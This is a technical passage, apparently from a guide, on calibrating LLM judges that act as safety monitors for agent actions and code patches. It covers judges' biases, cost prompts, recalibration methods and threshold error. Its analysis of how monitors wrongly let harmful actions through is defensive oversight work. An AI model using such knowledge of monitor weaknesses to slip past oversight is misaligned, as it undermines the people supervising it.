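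Calibration error fell for all ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most proportionally, from 8.9% to 3.8% in the paper's calibration plot and from 9.1% to 3.3% in its main results. The error fell from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4, and only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Almost all of the improvement came from the warning. When Hsiao tested the two additions separately, the warning reduced the error on every model, by between 1 and 7 points. Arguing both sides had almost no effect on average, and adding it to the warning made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 about 2 points worse. Arguing both sides did make the older models spread their scores more evenly over the scale. This gives more options for where to set a threshold, but it is only useful if the added differences in score track real differences in risk.

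The second half of the warning describes the judge as "especially overconfident" when it answers False and prompts it to look for a reading on which the claim is supported. False means rejection on this task, so this wording pushes scores towards acceptance. That suited AggreFact, where the baseline judges were overconfident in their rejections. In the running example, where false accepts are the worse error, the same wording could lower the risk scores of some bad actions from just above the threshold to below it. An engineer who borrows the warning should first check on labelled cases which way the monitor errs.

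Earlier work mostly recommended token probabilities over stated confidence, but Hsiao's broader claim is that this advice no longer holds for newer models. The evidence comes from SummEval, in which experts rated machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts agreed closely about whether a summary was faithful to the article and much less about whether it was relevant. On GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, scores from token probabilities held up better than stated confidence as expert agreement fell. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence held up better, and it also tracked the experts' ratings more closely than it had on the older models.

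That comparison covers three qualities of a summary and four models, all from one company because no other leading family still offered token probabilities over several releases. The two methods also used different prompts, one asking for a rating and the other for a verdict with a confidence. Newer models were not better calibrated to begin with. With the baseline prompt, the average error was 11.3% for the five older models and 11.0% for the five newer ones, and with the full prompt it was 6.7% and 7.9%. The full prompt lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points on average but raised the newer models' by 0.7.

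Most engineers will use stated confidence anyway, because they no longer have access to the alternative. The result is still a reason to repeat the comparison with each new model, since a prompt that helped one generation of models can hurt another.

### Every judge has a criterion of its own

A judge asked for a verdict has to draw the line somewhere, even if nobody has told it where. Dong and colleagues measured where 44 open models draw it. Their earlier-mentioned comparison of strictness across benchmarks had no common zero, since each benchmark has its own mix of cases, so they built a test that does. Each of its 1,880 questions describes an object in some state, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool, such as a humidifier, is a wise choice. A fixed rule computes how much closer to normal the tool would bring the object, on a scale from −3 to +3. The correct answer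 is Yes whenever this evidence score, E, is above zero. They then fitted each model's answers to the curve

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a is the model's sensitivity. The crossing point τ is its criterion, the level of evidence at which the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No. A τ above zero means the model approves less often than it should.

Of the 21 models whose criterion they could place reliably with reasoning switched off, 18 had a τ above zero. The median model approved only 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. Nine of the 21 never reached a 50% approval rate at any level of evidence, so their exact τ values are extrapolations and only the signs are informative. Strictness also didn't follow from size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10, so replacing the first with the second would make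 the judge permissive instead of strict.

Part of the reluctance was a preference for the word "No". The researchers reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant approval. Four of them, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, kept answering "No" and so switched from disapproving to approving. The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for the word preference. A monitor that prefers "No" would block too much if the prompt asked "Is this command safe?" and let too much through if it asked "Is this command harmful?". Asking about labelled cases both ways is an easy way to check for this preference.

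The models also responded to the direction of the evidence but ignored its strength. None approved actions reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A bare verdict from such a judge gives little information about how clear the case was, which is another reason to ask for a score.

Researchers can deliberately shift a model's criterion. They did this in the steering experiment described earlier, but they picked steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its starting value, so the experiment cannot show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, which trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. All four became more likely to approve, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, although the measurements for two were too noisy to rule out a modest one. On outside benchmarks, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points for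 models that had initially leaned toward rejecting. For models that had initially leaned toward approving, the same shift usually lowered accuracy, by about ten points in the worst case.

Dong and colleagues also tested a much simpler adjustment for cases where the model's answer was a single token. They added a constant to the log-odds of that answer, choosing the constant from 50 labelled examples. This matched or beat steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The adjustment is equivalent to moving the threshold on the score, so an engineer with a usable score gains little from steering.

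### Temperature is a poor strictness control

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Raising it divides all the logits by a larger number, which seems comparable to shifting an observer's criterion to make them more or less cautious. Cacioli tested this comparison at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. If the comparison held, changing the temperature would move the criterion without changing the area under the ROC curve.

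Raising the temperature changed both c and the area under the curve. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on one set of trivia questions, c went from −2.51 to −1.43 and the area under the curve rose from 0.75 to 0.86, even though accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes which answer the model gives, and it also spreads out the log-probabilities, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart by that measure. The sizes of these effects may not carry over from such small models to a large judge. A threshold chosen at one temperature applies only at that temperature, so anyone who changes the temperature should choose the threshold again.

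Cacioli also tried system prompts that told the models to be liberal or conservative, but these produced no graded change in the criterion, c. The conservative prompt shifted c by at most 0.11, lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the two instruction-tuned models refuse to answer in 8% to 11% of cases.

### What happens when the prompt states the costs

A more precise instruction might work better than "be conservative". An engineer could tell the judge exactly how bad each type of error would be, and even include the resulting threshold in the prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI code reviewers in *When Policies Change Probabilities*.

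They collected 720 patches (proposed code changes) for 360 issues in Python projects. Each issue had one patch that passed the project's tests and one that failed them, so exactly half of the patches were bad. The four reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. For each of the 400 patches in the test set, every reviewer saw two prompts and had to report a probability of failure and a verdict each time. The prompts contained the same issue, the same patch, the same surrounding code and the same one-word warning or all-clear from a separate monitor. Only the costs and the threshold differed:

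- In the equal-cost prompt, each kind of error costs 1, and the reviewer should reject at a probability of 50% or more.
- In the 10:1 prompt, a false accept costs 10 and a false reject costs 1, and the reviewer should reject at 1/11 or more, about 9.1%.

Neither line contains information about the patch, so the verdict should change but the probability should not. Instead, the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. To check that the reviewers responded sensibly to relevant information, Kudum and colleagues also changed the stated share of patches that fail from 50% to 10%. This lowered the probabilities by 9 to 24 points, as it should.

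Some of the movement has nothing to do with costs, because a reviewer can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore repeated identical calls on a smaller set of 40 cases per reviewer and compared the two kinds of movement, again in percentage points:

| Reviewer | Costs changed | Nothing changed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
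| Grok | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

So the costs added between 2 and 7 points, and for DeepSeek the effect on the size of the movement could be zero. The headline figures of 13.6 to 16.9 points overstate the costs' effect. The middle column shows that scores move by 5 to 15 points between identical calls, which makes them unreliable for setting a threshold at 9%, and even more so at 2%.

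The estimates that did change moved in an unhelpful direction. On a matched set of cases, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 gave failure probabilities 7 to 10 points lower on average after being told that false accepts were ten times as bad. Grok's average barely changed.

The effect on decisions was large. This table gives the average loss per issue, summed over the good and the bad patch. Rejecting both patches gives a loss of 1, for the good patch, and accepting both gives a loss of 10.

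| Reviewer | Reviewer's own verdicts, 10:1 prompt | Threshold applied in code, probabilities from 10:1 prompt | Threshold applied in code, probabilities from equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

When the prompt included the costs, every reviewer did worse than a rule that rejects every patch. GPT-5.5's cost of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, although it was told to accept only patches with less than a 9.1% chance of failing.

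The last two columns apply the same threshold in the same way and differ only in the prompt that produced the probabilities. Switching to the equal-cost probabilities removed most of the excess cost for every reviewer, including DeepSeek, and each of the four improvements was statistically significant. Failing to follow the rule was a smaller problem. Apart from DeepSeek, the reviewers' verdicts agreed with their own stated probabilities on 88% to 98% of calls. Using a more accurate reviewer did not prevent the excess cost either, since GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate probabilities of the four when the prompt mentioned no costs but the verdicts with the highest cost when it did.

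Mistral's answers suggest that stating a threshold in the prompt can distort a judge's risk estimate. When the separate monitor gave the all-clear and the prompt printed the 9.1% threshold to twelve decimal places, Mistral reported exactly that number as the probability of failure in 37 of 80 cases. It never did so in the 80 matching cases without that threshold. When the researchers raised the cost ratio to 20 and printed the new threshold, Mistral reported the new number in 18 of 40 cases. It rejected the patch every time, as the prompt required when the probability equaled the threshold. The experiment does not show whether the model copied the number, used it as an anchor, or chose to reject first and then supplied a probability to match. Grok and GPT-5.5 never reported the threshold as their estimate, and DeepSeek did so only occasionally. The costs and the threshold always changed together,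 so nobody knows whether stating the costs alone would do the same harm.

### What separating the score from the costs achieves

Kudum and colleagues also built the alternative, in which the reviewer sees only the issue and the code and reports a probability of failure. An ordinary program then recalibrates that probability, combines it with the separate monitor's score, and applies the threshold. With equal penalties, this worked reasonably well. The system accepted 58% to 68% of patches, with a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting everything.

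At 10:1 it accepted no patches, so its cost was exactly 1. That is much better than 3.74 but no better than having no reviewer and merging nothing. The equal-cost probabilities in the table come close to the same result, since they led to at most 2.25% of patches being accepted.

Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result for scores this weak. With half of the patches bad, accepting one at a threshold of 1/11 requires evidence at least ten times as likely to come from a good patch as from a bad one. The best reviewer scored the failing patch as riskier in 73.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. If the evidence were normally distributed with equal variance for good and bad patches, fewer than 1 patch in 100 would have evidence that strong. The separated design therefore worked as intended, but it was of little use because the reviewers' evidence was too weak.

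The finding that separation leaves nothing to accept also depends on the 50% failure rate. If only 10% of patches failed, an average patch would already be close to the 1/11 threshold, and slightly favourable evidence would be enough to accept it. In the running example, where 1% of actions are bad, the best policy accepts about nine actions in ten. The finding is therefore specific to this benchmark, which Kudum and colleagues acknowledge is not a natural sample of code changes. The comparison between the two prompts doesn't depend on the failure rate in the same way, because both are tested on the same patches.

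### Costs in the prompt or in code

When the monitor can produce a usable score, code should apply the costs of errors afterwards. The only direct evidence for this is a study of four reviewers, but there are also practical reasons. If the score already reflects those costs, nobody can reuse it after the costs change, compare it with last month's scores, or give it to a team that weighs the errors differently. Keeping the two separate takes little work, because the cost rule is one line of arithmetic.

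The same goes for other arithmetic on probabilities. In another experiment, Kudum and colleagues gave the reviewers a warning or an all-clear of known reliability, and compared asking them to take it into account with calculating its effect in code. For example, if a signal is right 80% of the time, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 4, which turns a 20% risk into 50%. Doing the calculation in code gave more accurate probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons.

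Facts about the case still belong in the prompt, even when they also affect the costs. For example, whether a branch is on a shared server helps the monitor judge whether the user meant to delete it. The number of minutes of engineering time a wrong deletion would waste doesn't help with that judgment, and the code can look it up. Kudum and colleagues also do not rule out a single prompt that makes the model commit to a risk estimate before it reads the costs. They did not test one, but anyone who builds one can use their check, which is to change the costs while holding the case fixed and see whether the score moves more than it does between identical calls.

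Telling a monitor in its prompt how bad each kind of error is makes sense when no usable score exists. A commercial filter may return only "allowed" or "blocked". A judge may give 0% or 100% to nearly everything, so that every threshold produces the same verdicts. There may be no time or budget for repeated samples. The prompt's wording is then the only control left, and saying which error is worse is better than leaving the balance to the model's default. At least one deployed filter is already instructed to err towards blocking.

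Such an instruction may not have the effect it describes. Cacioli's conservative prompt hardly moved the criterion, and the 10:1 prompt lowered most reviewers' risk estimates when caution called for raising them. It is best to treat each wording as a separate monitor and measure its catch rate and false-reject rate on labelled cases. The engineer can then calculate each wording's expected loss and keep the one with the lowest. Choosing among wordings gives less precise control than setting a threshold, because no wording corresponds to a ratio of exactly 50. If the only two wordings behaved like the strict and lenient monitors compared earlier, the engineer would have no option between them.

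## Correcting for miscalibration: recalibrate or move the threshold

Suppose the monitor in the running example ranks actions exactly as before, but its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], are twice what they should be, which makes it overconfident. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50% and negative below it, so doubling them pushes low scores towards 0% and high scores towards 100%. An action with a true risk of 7% now gets a score of about 0.6%. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) reports a similar problem in naive Bayes models, which wrongly treat related clues as independent and push their probabilities towards 0 and 1.

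If the engineer keeps the threshold at 1/51, just under 2%, the system now rejects an action only when its true risk is at least 12%. It rejects 101 good actions a day instead of 890 but lets through 62.5 bad ones instead of 25.5, so the daily cost rises from about 2,165 to about 3,227. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so the right threshold moves from odds of 1 to 50 to odds of 1 to 2,500, or about 0.04% on the reported scale. The system then rejects the same actions as the calibrated monitor did, and the cost returns to 2,165.

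The damage depends on how unequal the costs are:

| C_FA / C_FR | Daily cost, calibrated scores | Daily cost, doubled log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | none |
| 10 | 716 | 797 | 11% |
| 50 | 2,165 | 3,227 | 49% |
| 200 | 4,323 | 10,024 | 132% |

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%, where the log-odds are 0, so doubling the log-odds doesn't change any decisions. At a cost ratio of 200, the overconfident monitor does slightly worse than rejecting every action, which costs 9,900. Its expected calibration error is still less than one percentage point, because most actions are good and score close to zero with or without the overconfidence.

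### Why both remedies work

An engineer can correct for miscalibration by recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating makes the best possible use of the score. A rule that uses only the score must treat all cases with the same score p alike. The best such rule recalibrates p to c(p), the share of those cases that are bad, and rejects when c(p) is at least the usual cost threshold, t* = C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

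When the system's verdict at score p differs from the best one, the average loss per case, or regret, is the difference between the expected costs of accepting and rejecting, which simplifies to

(C_FA + C_FR) × |c(p) − t*|

and when the verdicts agree it is zero. For the action that the overconfident monitor scores at 0.6%, c(p) is 7% and t* is 2%, so accepting it has a regret of 51 × 0.05, or about 2.5. The regrets of all the actions scored between 0.04% and 2% add up to the extra 1,062 a day.

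Moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating if the calibration curve never falls as the score rises. Once such a curve reaches t*, it stays at or above t* for every higher score, so the cases worth rejecting are those above a single point on the reported scale. A threshold at that point gives the same verdicts as recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the two remedies equally demanding because both require an estimate of the calibration curve, but moving the threshold requires only an estimate of where the curve crosses t*.

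### When to prefer recalibration

Moving the threshold is enough for a single decision with a fixed cost ratio, but the new threshold is right only for that ratio. For the overconfident monitor, the right threshold is 0.25% at a ratio of 20 and 0.0025% at a ratio of 200. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a monitor has zero regret at every cost ratio only if it is calibrated. If a score p differs from the true risk c(p), acting on the score gives the wrong decision when the cost threshold is halfway between them. Recalibrating the scores is therefore better for a system that applies a stricter threshold to shared servers than to the user's own machine, or for two teams that weigh the errors differently.

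Recalibration is also preferable when something else uses the score as an input. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) describes an email system where one model estimates whether a message is important and a spam model uses that estimate. If the first model's scores become too high, a new threshold corrects that model's own decisions, but the spam model still receives the inflated scores and lets more spam through.

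In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared keeping all the judges in a panel with keeping only the five most accurate, and recalibrated the combined score in both cases. Keeping all of them gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks. In Li's idealised model, where judges err independently, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70%, because a fitted weight can reverse its vote.

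Moving the threshold fails when the calibration curve falls as scores rise. Suppose a monitor scores every command it cannot parse at 3%, and 6% of those commands are bad, while only 1% of the commands it scores at 5% are bad. The system should reject the first group and accept the second, but no single threshold can do that because the first group has the lower score. Recalibration can, but only if the method lets the fitted curve fall as well as rise.

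### Four ways to fit the correction

Recalibration fits a function on labelled cases. In this table, z is the log-odds of the reported score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Method | Recalibrated probability | What the fit chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | One number, T |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Two numbers, a and b |
| Histogram binning | Share of bad cases in the score's group | One share for each group |
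| Isotonic regression | Step function that never falls | The position and height of each step |

A temperature of 2 would repair the overconfident monitor exactly. This temperature is applied to the finished score and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. But temperature scaling always leaves a score of 50% at 50%, so it cannot correct a monitor that leans towards one verdict. Platt scaling can, through b, the kind of constant that Dong and colleagues added to models' log-odds. If a is negative, Platt scaling reverses the monitor's whole ranking, and a small sample can produce a negative value by accident. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tests whether a recalibration fitted on one domain works for LLM judges on another, prevents this by requiring a to be at least zero. Of the four methods, only histogram binning can fit a curve that rises in some places and falls in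 others.

Here is a worked fit. Imagine that someone labels 2,000 of the overconfident monitor's actions and finds 20 bad ones:

| Reported score | Typical score | Actions | Bad | Share bad | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1,665 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% to 0.04% | 0.02% | 140 | 3 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
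| 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| 1% to 10% | 3% | 30 | 4 | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Above 10% | 30% | 13 | 5 | 38% | 38% | 34% |

With histogram binning, which uses the "share bad" column directly, the system would reject actions in the second row but accept higher-scoring ones in the third, because of a chance dip from 2.1% to 1.0%. Isotonic regression removes such dips with a procedure called pool-adjacent-violators, which goes through the groups in order of score and merges two neighbours wherever the share falls, giving both their combined share. Here it merges the second and third rows, which together have 4 bad actions out of 240, or 1.7%. That is below the cost threshold of just under 2%, so the system accepts both groups and starts to reject at a reported score of 0.2%.

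If one more of those 240 actions had been bad, the merged share would have been 2.1%, and rejection would have started at 0.01% instead. A single label can therefore move the fitted threshold by a factor of 20. Yet over a normal day the two thresholds lead to total losses of about 2,400 and 2,370, and both remove more than three quarters of the extra loss caused by overconfidence. The next section covers how much a fitted threshold varies from sample to sample.

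The Platt column comes from a logistic regression on the typical scores, which gives a = 0.45 and b = −0.29, compared with true values of 0.5 and 0. The fitted curve crosses the cost threshold at a reported score of 0.03%, which costs about 2,170 a day, almost the minimum. This example unfairly favors Platt scaling because the invented distortion is a straight line in log-odds, exactly the shape Platt scaling assumes.

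### Behaviour at very low scores

When a false accept is by far the worse error, the threshold lies among the lowest scores, where there are plenty of labelled good cases but few bad ones. Histogram binning can do harm there. Suppose the engineer sorts the overconfident monitor's scores into ten groups of equal width, so that the lowest group runs from 0% to 10%. Only 0.8% of the actions in that group are bad, so the system accepts all of them, including some with a true risk of nearly 25%. The daily cost is about 3,890, higher than with no correction, even though the new scores are almost perfectly calibrated. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, also found that methods that group scores often made predictions worse while improving the standard measures of calibration error. Narrower groups at the low end, like those in the worked fit, reduce the problem.

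Platt scaling and temperature scaling have the opposite weakness. Each fits a single curve to all the cases, so the estimate at 0.04% partly depends on cases scored at 30%. Scores near zero can also strongly influence the fit. A score of exactly zero has infinite log-odds, so the engineer has to replace it with some small number, and the choice of number can change the fit. Khan and Misri (2026) met this problem in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* with Laya, an open model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each. The probabilities had been rounded to four decimal places. On questions with 12 options, the fitted temperature was 4.20 when they replaced zeros with one in a billion, 2.84 with one in a million and 2.25 with one in 20,000. The average calibration error hardly changed, but the choice could still shift a threshold far out in the tail.

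Coarse scores raise the cost here too. If the overconfident monitor reported whole percentages, it would score 49 of the 100 bad actions and 9,661 of the good ones at 0%. The best threshold on those scores would cost about 2,690 a day. An engineer who expects to use a very low threshold should store the raw log-odds where the model provides them.

### Which method to use

*CalArena* found that methods based on a logistic curve, which include Platt scaling, were consistently the best, and that smooth methods systematically beat methods that group scores. In hate-speech experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, isotonic regression improved decisions more than Platt scaling, histogram binning or two newer recalibration methods. The results may differ because *CalArena* scored the probabilities themselves, while Perez-Lebel and colleagues scored decisions at 11 thresholds. The amount of labelled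 data may also matter.

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) studied models trained on data with most of the common cases removed, which distorts the models' probabilities. Platt scaling on the log-odds generally beat isotonic regression when the outcome was rare and the calibration set small. Isotonic regression did better with more frequent outcomes and larger calibration sets. The best method overall was a version of Platt scaling that fits a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Traditional Platt scaling, which uses the raw probability instead of its log-odds, did very badly at true probabilities above 0.2.

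Khan and Misri measured how many labels each recalibration method needs. They sorted 1,065 questions by type and number of options, fitted a separate correction for each group and tested it on held-out questions. Temperature scaling needed 10 labelled questions per group to cut the average calibration error by about a third, Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error, 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Isotonic regression appeared to have no error on the questions used for fitting, but its error averaged 0.074 on held-out questions.

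These counts are too low for a monitor of rare harms. Laya was wrong on about 30% of the questions, so even ten labels usually included a few errors. In the running example, 80 randomly chosen actions would contain fewer than one bad action on average.

Findings on temperature scaling also conflict. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it popular by showing that adjusting one number was often enough. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, it reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. But *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective, while Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression gave similar results to one another. That paper argues there is usually no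 need to restrict the correction to one number, since Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case.

For a monitor of rare harms, Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible first choice because it can correct both overconfidence and a lean towards one verdict with only two fitted numbers. A useful check is to compare the fitted curve with the actual share of bad cases just above and just below the threshold. If enough bad cases fall there to show a clear bend, isotonic regression or a smoothly bending curve will fit better.

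### When a fit makes the scores worse

A correction fitted on a few dozen cases can do more harm than good. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for JEV, the judge that returns label probabilities without writing text. They tested each temperature on held-out cases from the same benchmark using log loss, where lower is better and confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

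| Benchmark | Cases used for fitting | Temperature | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (false claims) | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| JudgeBench (hard comparisons) | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| RewardBench (ordinary comparisons) | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |

Temperature scaling helped on HaluEval, where JEV's calibration error was 7 points, but hurt on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The error on those two was already only 1 and 3 points, so there was little to gain and a noisy fit could easily make calibration worse. Any recalibration reproduces errors in the labels it is fitted to. Some of HaluEval's labels are wrong, so part of the apparent gain there may have come from lowering JEV's confidence in correct judgments.

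JEV's scores also needed sharpening on one benchmark and softening on the other two, so a single temperature would have worsened calibration on at least one. Khan and Misri saw this happen with Laya, a model that was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised its overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173.

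### Cases with equal scores and different risks

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the average risk of the actions that receive it. Suppose 1,000 actions in the running example all have a calibrated score of 1.5%, so 15 of them are bad. The cost rule accepts them all, for a cost of 15 × 50, or 750. But if 800 of the actions affect only the user's own machine and include 4 bad ones, while the other 200 affect a shared server and include 11, the risks in the two groups are 0.5% and 5.5%. A system that accepted the first group and rejected the second would accept 4 bad actions and reject 189 good ones, for a cost of 4 × 50 + 189, or 389. Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can separate the two groups, because all 1,000 actions have the same score.

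The variance of the true risks among cases with the same score is called the grouping loss. In this example it is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.04², or 0.0004. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds on the regret it causes. Write G for the grouping loss at a given score. The regret per case is at most

½ (C_FA + C_FR) × [√(G + (c(p) − t*)²) − |c(p) − t*|]

and, when c(p) is below t*, at least

(C_FA + C_FR) × [G − c(p) × (t* − c(p))]

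or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is largest when c(p) equals t*. There, even small differences in risk put some cases on the wrong side of the threshold. Far from the threshold, all the true risks may lie on the same side as their average, in which case knowing them would not change any verdict.

For the 1,000 actions, the bounds put the regret between 17 and 406, and the actual regret is 750 − 389 = 361. In this example, which has a very low threshold, the gap between the bounds is too wide to show whether a better monitor would be worth paying for, although Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe the gap as small enough to be informative.

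Their experiments are more encouraging. They used six pre-trained language models to detect hate speech in 14 datasets, with cost thresholds from 1% to 99%. The estimated regret from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions, whereas the usual calibration-error measures explained very little. Estimated grouping regret, taken as the midpoint of the two bounds, explained about half of the variation in what further training added on top of recalibration, while accuracy-type measures and calibration errors explained at most a tenth. Fine-tuning the last layer of a model, or training a second model on its output, improved decisions more than any recalibration method did, but training the second model could take ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

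### Calibrating within groups

Another remedy is multicalibration, which makes scores match frequencies within many groups of cases as well as overall. In the example, the engineer would record whether an action affects a shared server and fit a separate correction for each kind of action. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a version that finds the groups automatically by dividing up the model's internal representation of the text. It then replaces each score with the share of bad cases among those with the same score in the same group. This can never lead to worse decisions than ordinary recalibration if the shares are exact, but it can if they are estimated, because adding groups leaves fewer labelled cases in each. In the hate-speech experiments, multicalibration gained less than fine-tuning but took much less computation.

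Thresholds can differ by group as well, and Khan and Misri compared the two approaches directly. Laya was to answer a question itself when its confidence was high enough and otherwise leave it to a person, with a target of 10% wrong answers:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, one threshold | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Original scores, one threshold per group | 45.4% | 10.3% |
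| A temperature per group, one threshold | 46.3% | 10.5% |

Almost all of the gain came from treating the groups separately. Moving each group's threshold worked about as well as recalibrating each group's scores, as the theory predicts.

The choice of groups still matters. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic, so no single correction for that group could be right for both. The questions were also synthetic, and a language model supplied the labels. When Khan and Misri fitted the corrections on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, the average error within groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the sets. The 0.099 figure is a better guide to new traffic.

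### When only the size of the error is known

An engineer moving a monitor to a new product may have no labelled cases from it, only a rough idea of how far off the scores could be. For this situation, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over every monitor and every stream of cases that fit an assumed bound on miscalibration.

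Their example has a cost threshold of 5% and a case with a score of 4%. If scores are calibrated, the system should accept the case. Suppose instead that scores may be off by up to 6 percentage points. The true risk could then be as high as 10%, so accepting the case could be wrong by up to 5 points. The true risk cannot be below 0%, so rejecting the case could also be wrong by up to 5 points. Because these worst-case errors are equal at a score of 4%, that score becomes the new threshold. The threshold falls because a low score can understate the risk by more than it can overstate it.

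For a cost threshold t* below 50% and a maximum error of α at any score, with α itself no more than 50%, the rule is:

- If t* is at least α, keep the threshold at t*.
- If t* is between α/2 and α, lower it to 2t* − α.
- If t* is α/2 or less, reject everything.

For cost thresholds near 100%, a mirror-image rule raises the threshold. In the running example, a possible error of 3 points would lower the threshold from 2% to 0.9%, and an error of 4 points would mean rejecting every action. If the bound applies to the expected calibration error instead, the threshold becomes 1 + α − α/t* whenever t* is below α. In the running example, it reaches zero when α is only 2 points, which is less than the calibration error of every language-model judge in the previous section.

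Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The rule helped when the model had little training data, and when they applied the model to patients who had suffered from a lack of oxygen, a factor the model had not been given. In that group, the ordinary threshold sometimes led to worse decisions than using no model, and the adjusted threshold effectively removed the harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming too large an error made decisions worse. The version of the rule based on the maximum error often made them worse even when it used the model's actual maximum error.

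The overconfident monitor shows why such a bound is a poor substitute for labels. Its expected calibration error is below 1 point, so the version of the rule that uses expected error leaves the threshold at 2% and the daily cost at 3,227. Its maximum error is about 15 points, so the version that uses maximum error rejects everything, at a cost of 9,900. A bound gives the size of the errors but not their direction, which is what matters here. The isotonic fit to 2,000 labelled actions, only 20 of them bad, reduced the cost to about 2,400.

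## How many labelled cases a threshold needs

The 2,000 labelled actions used to fit the correction included only 20 bad ones, and most of the uncertainty about a threshold comes from the bad cases. At the best threshold in the running example, the monitor accepts 25.5% of bad actions and rejects 9% of good ones. Estimates of those rates from 2,000 random actions would typically be off by about 10 percentage points for the bad actions and 0.6 points for the good ones. The resulting error in the estimated daily cost would be about 490 from the 20 bad actions and about 60 from the 1,980 good ones.

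### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

An engineer with labelled cases will usually try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest cost on the sample. That threshold is nearly always exactly at the score of some bad case. If it were anywhere else, the engineer could raise it to the next bad case's score and accept more good cases without missing another bad one. Some new bad cases will score just below this threshold, and the monitor will miss them.

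Suppose the threshold is set at the j-th lowest score among n labelled bad cases. The miss rate, which is the share of bad cases accepted, is (j − 1)/n on the sample, but the true rate averages j/(n + 1). With 20 bad cases and a threshold at the sixth-lowest score, those rates are 25% and 28.6%, and the difference adds about 180 to the daily cost. This assumes that the engineer chose the sixth-lowest score in advance. Searching for the position with the lowest cost on the sample widens the gap, because the search favours positions where the sample understates the true cost.

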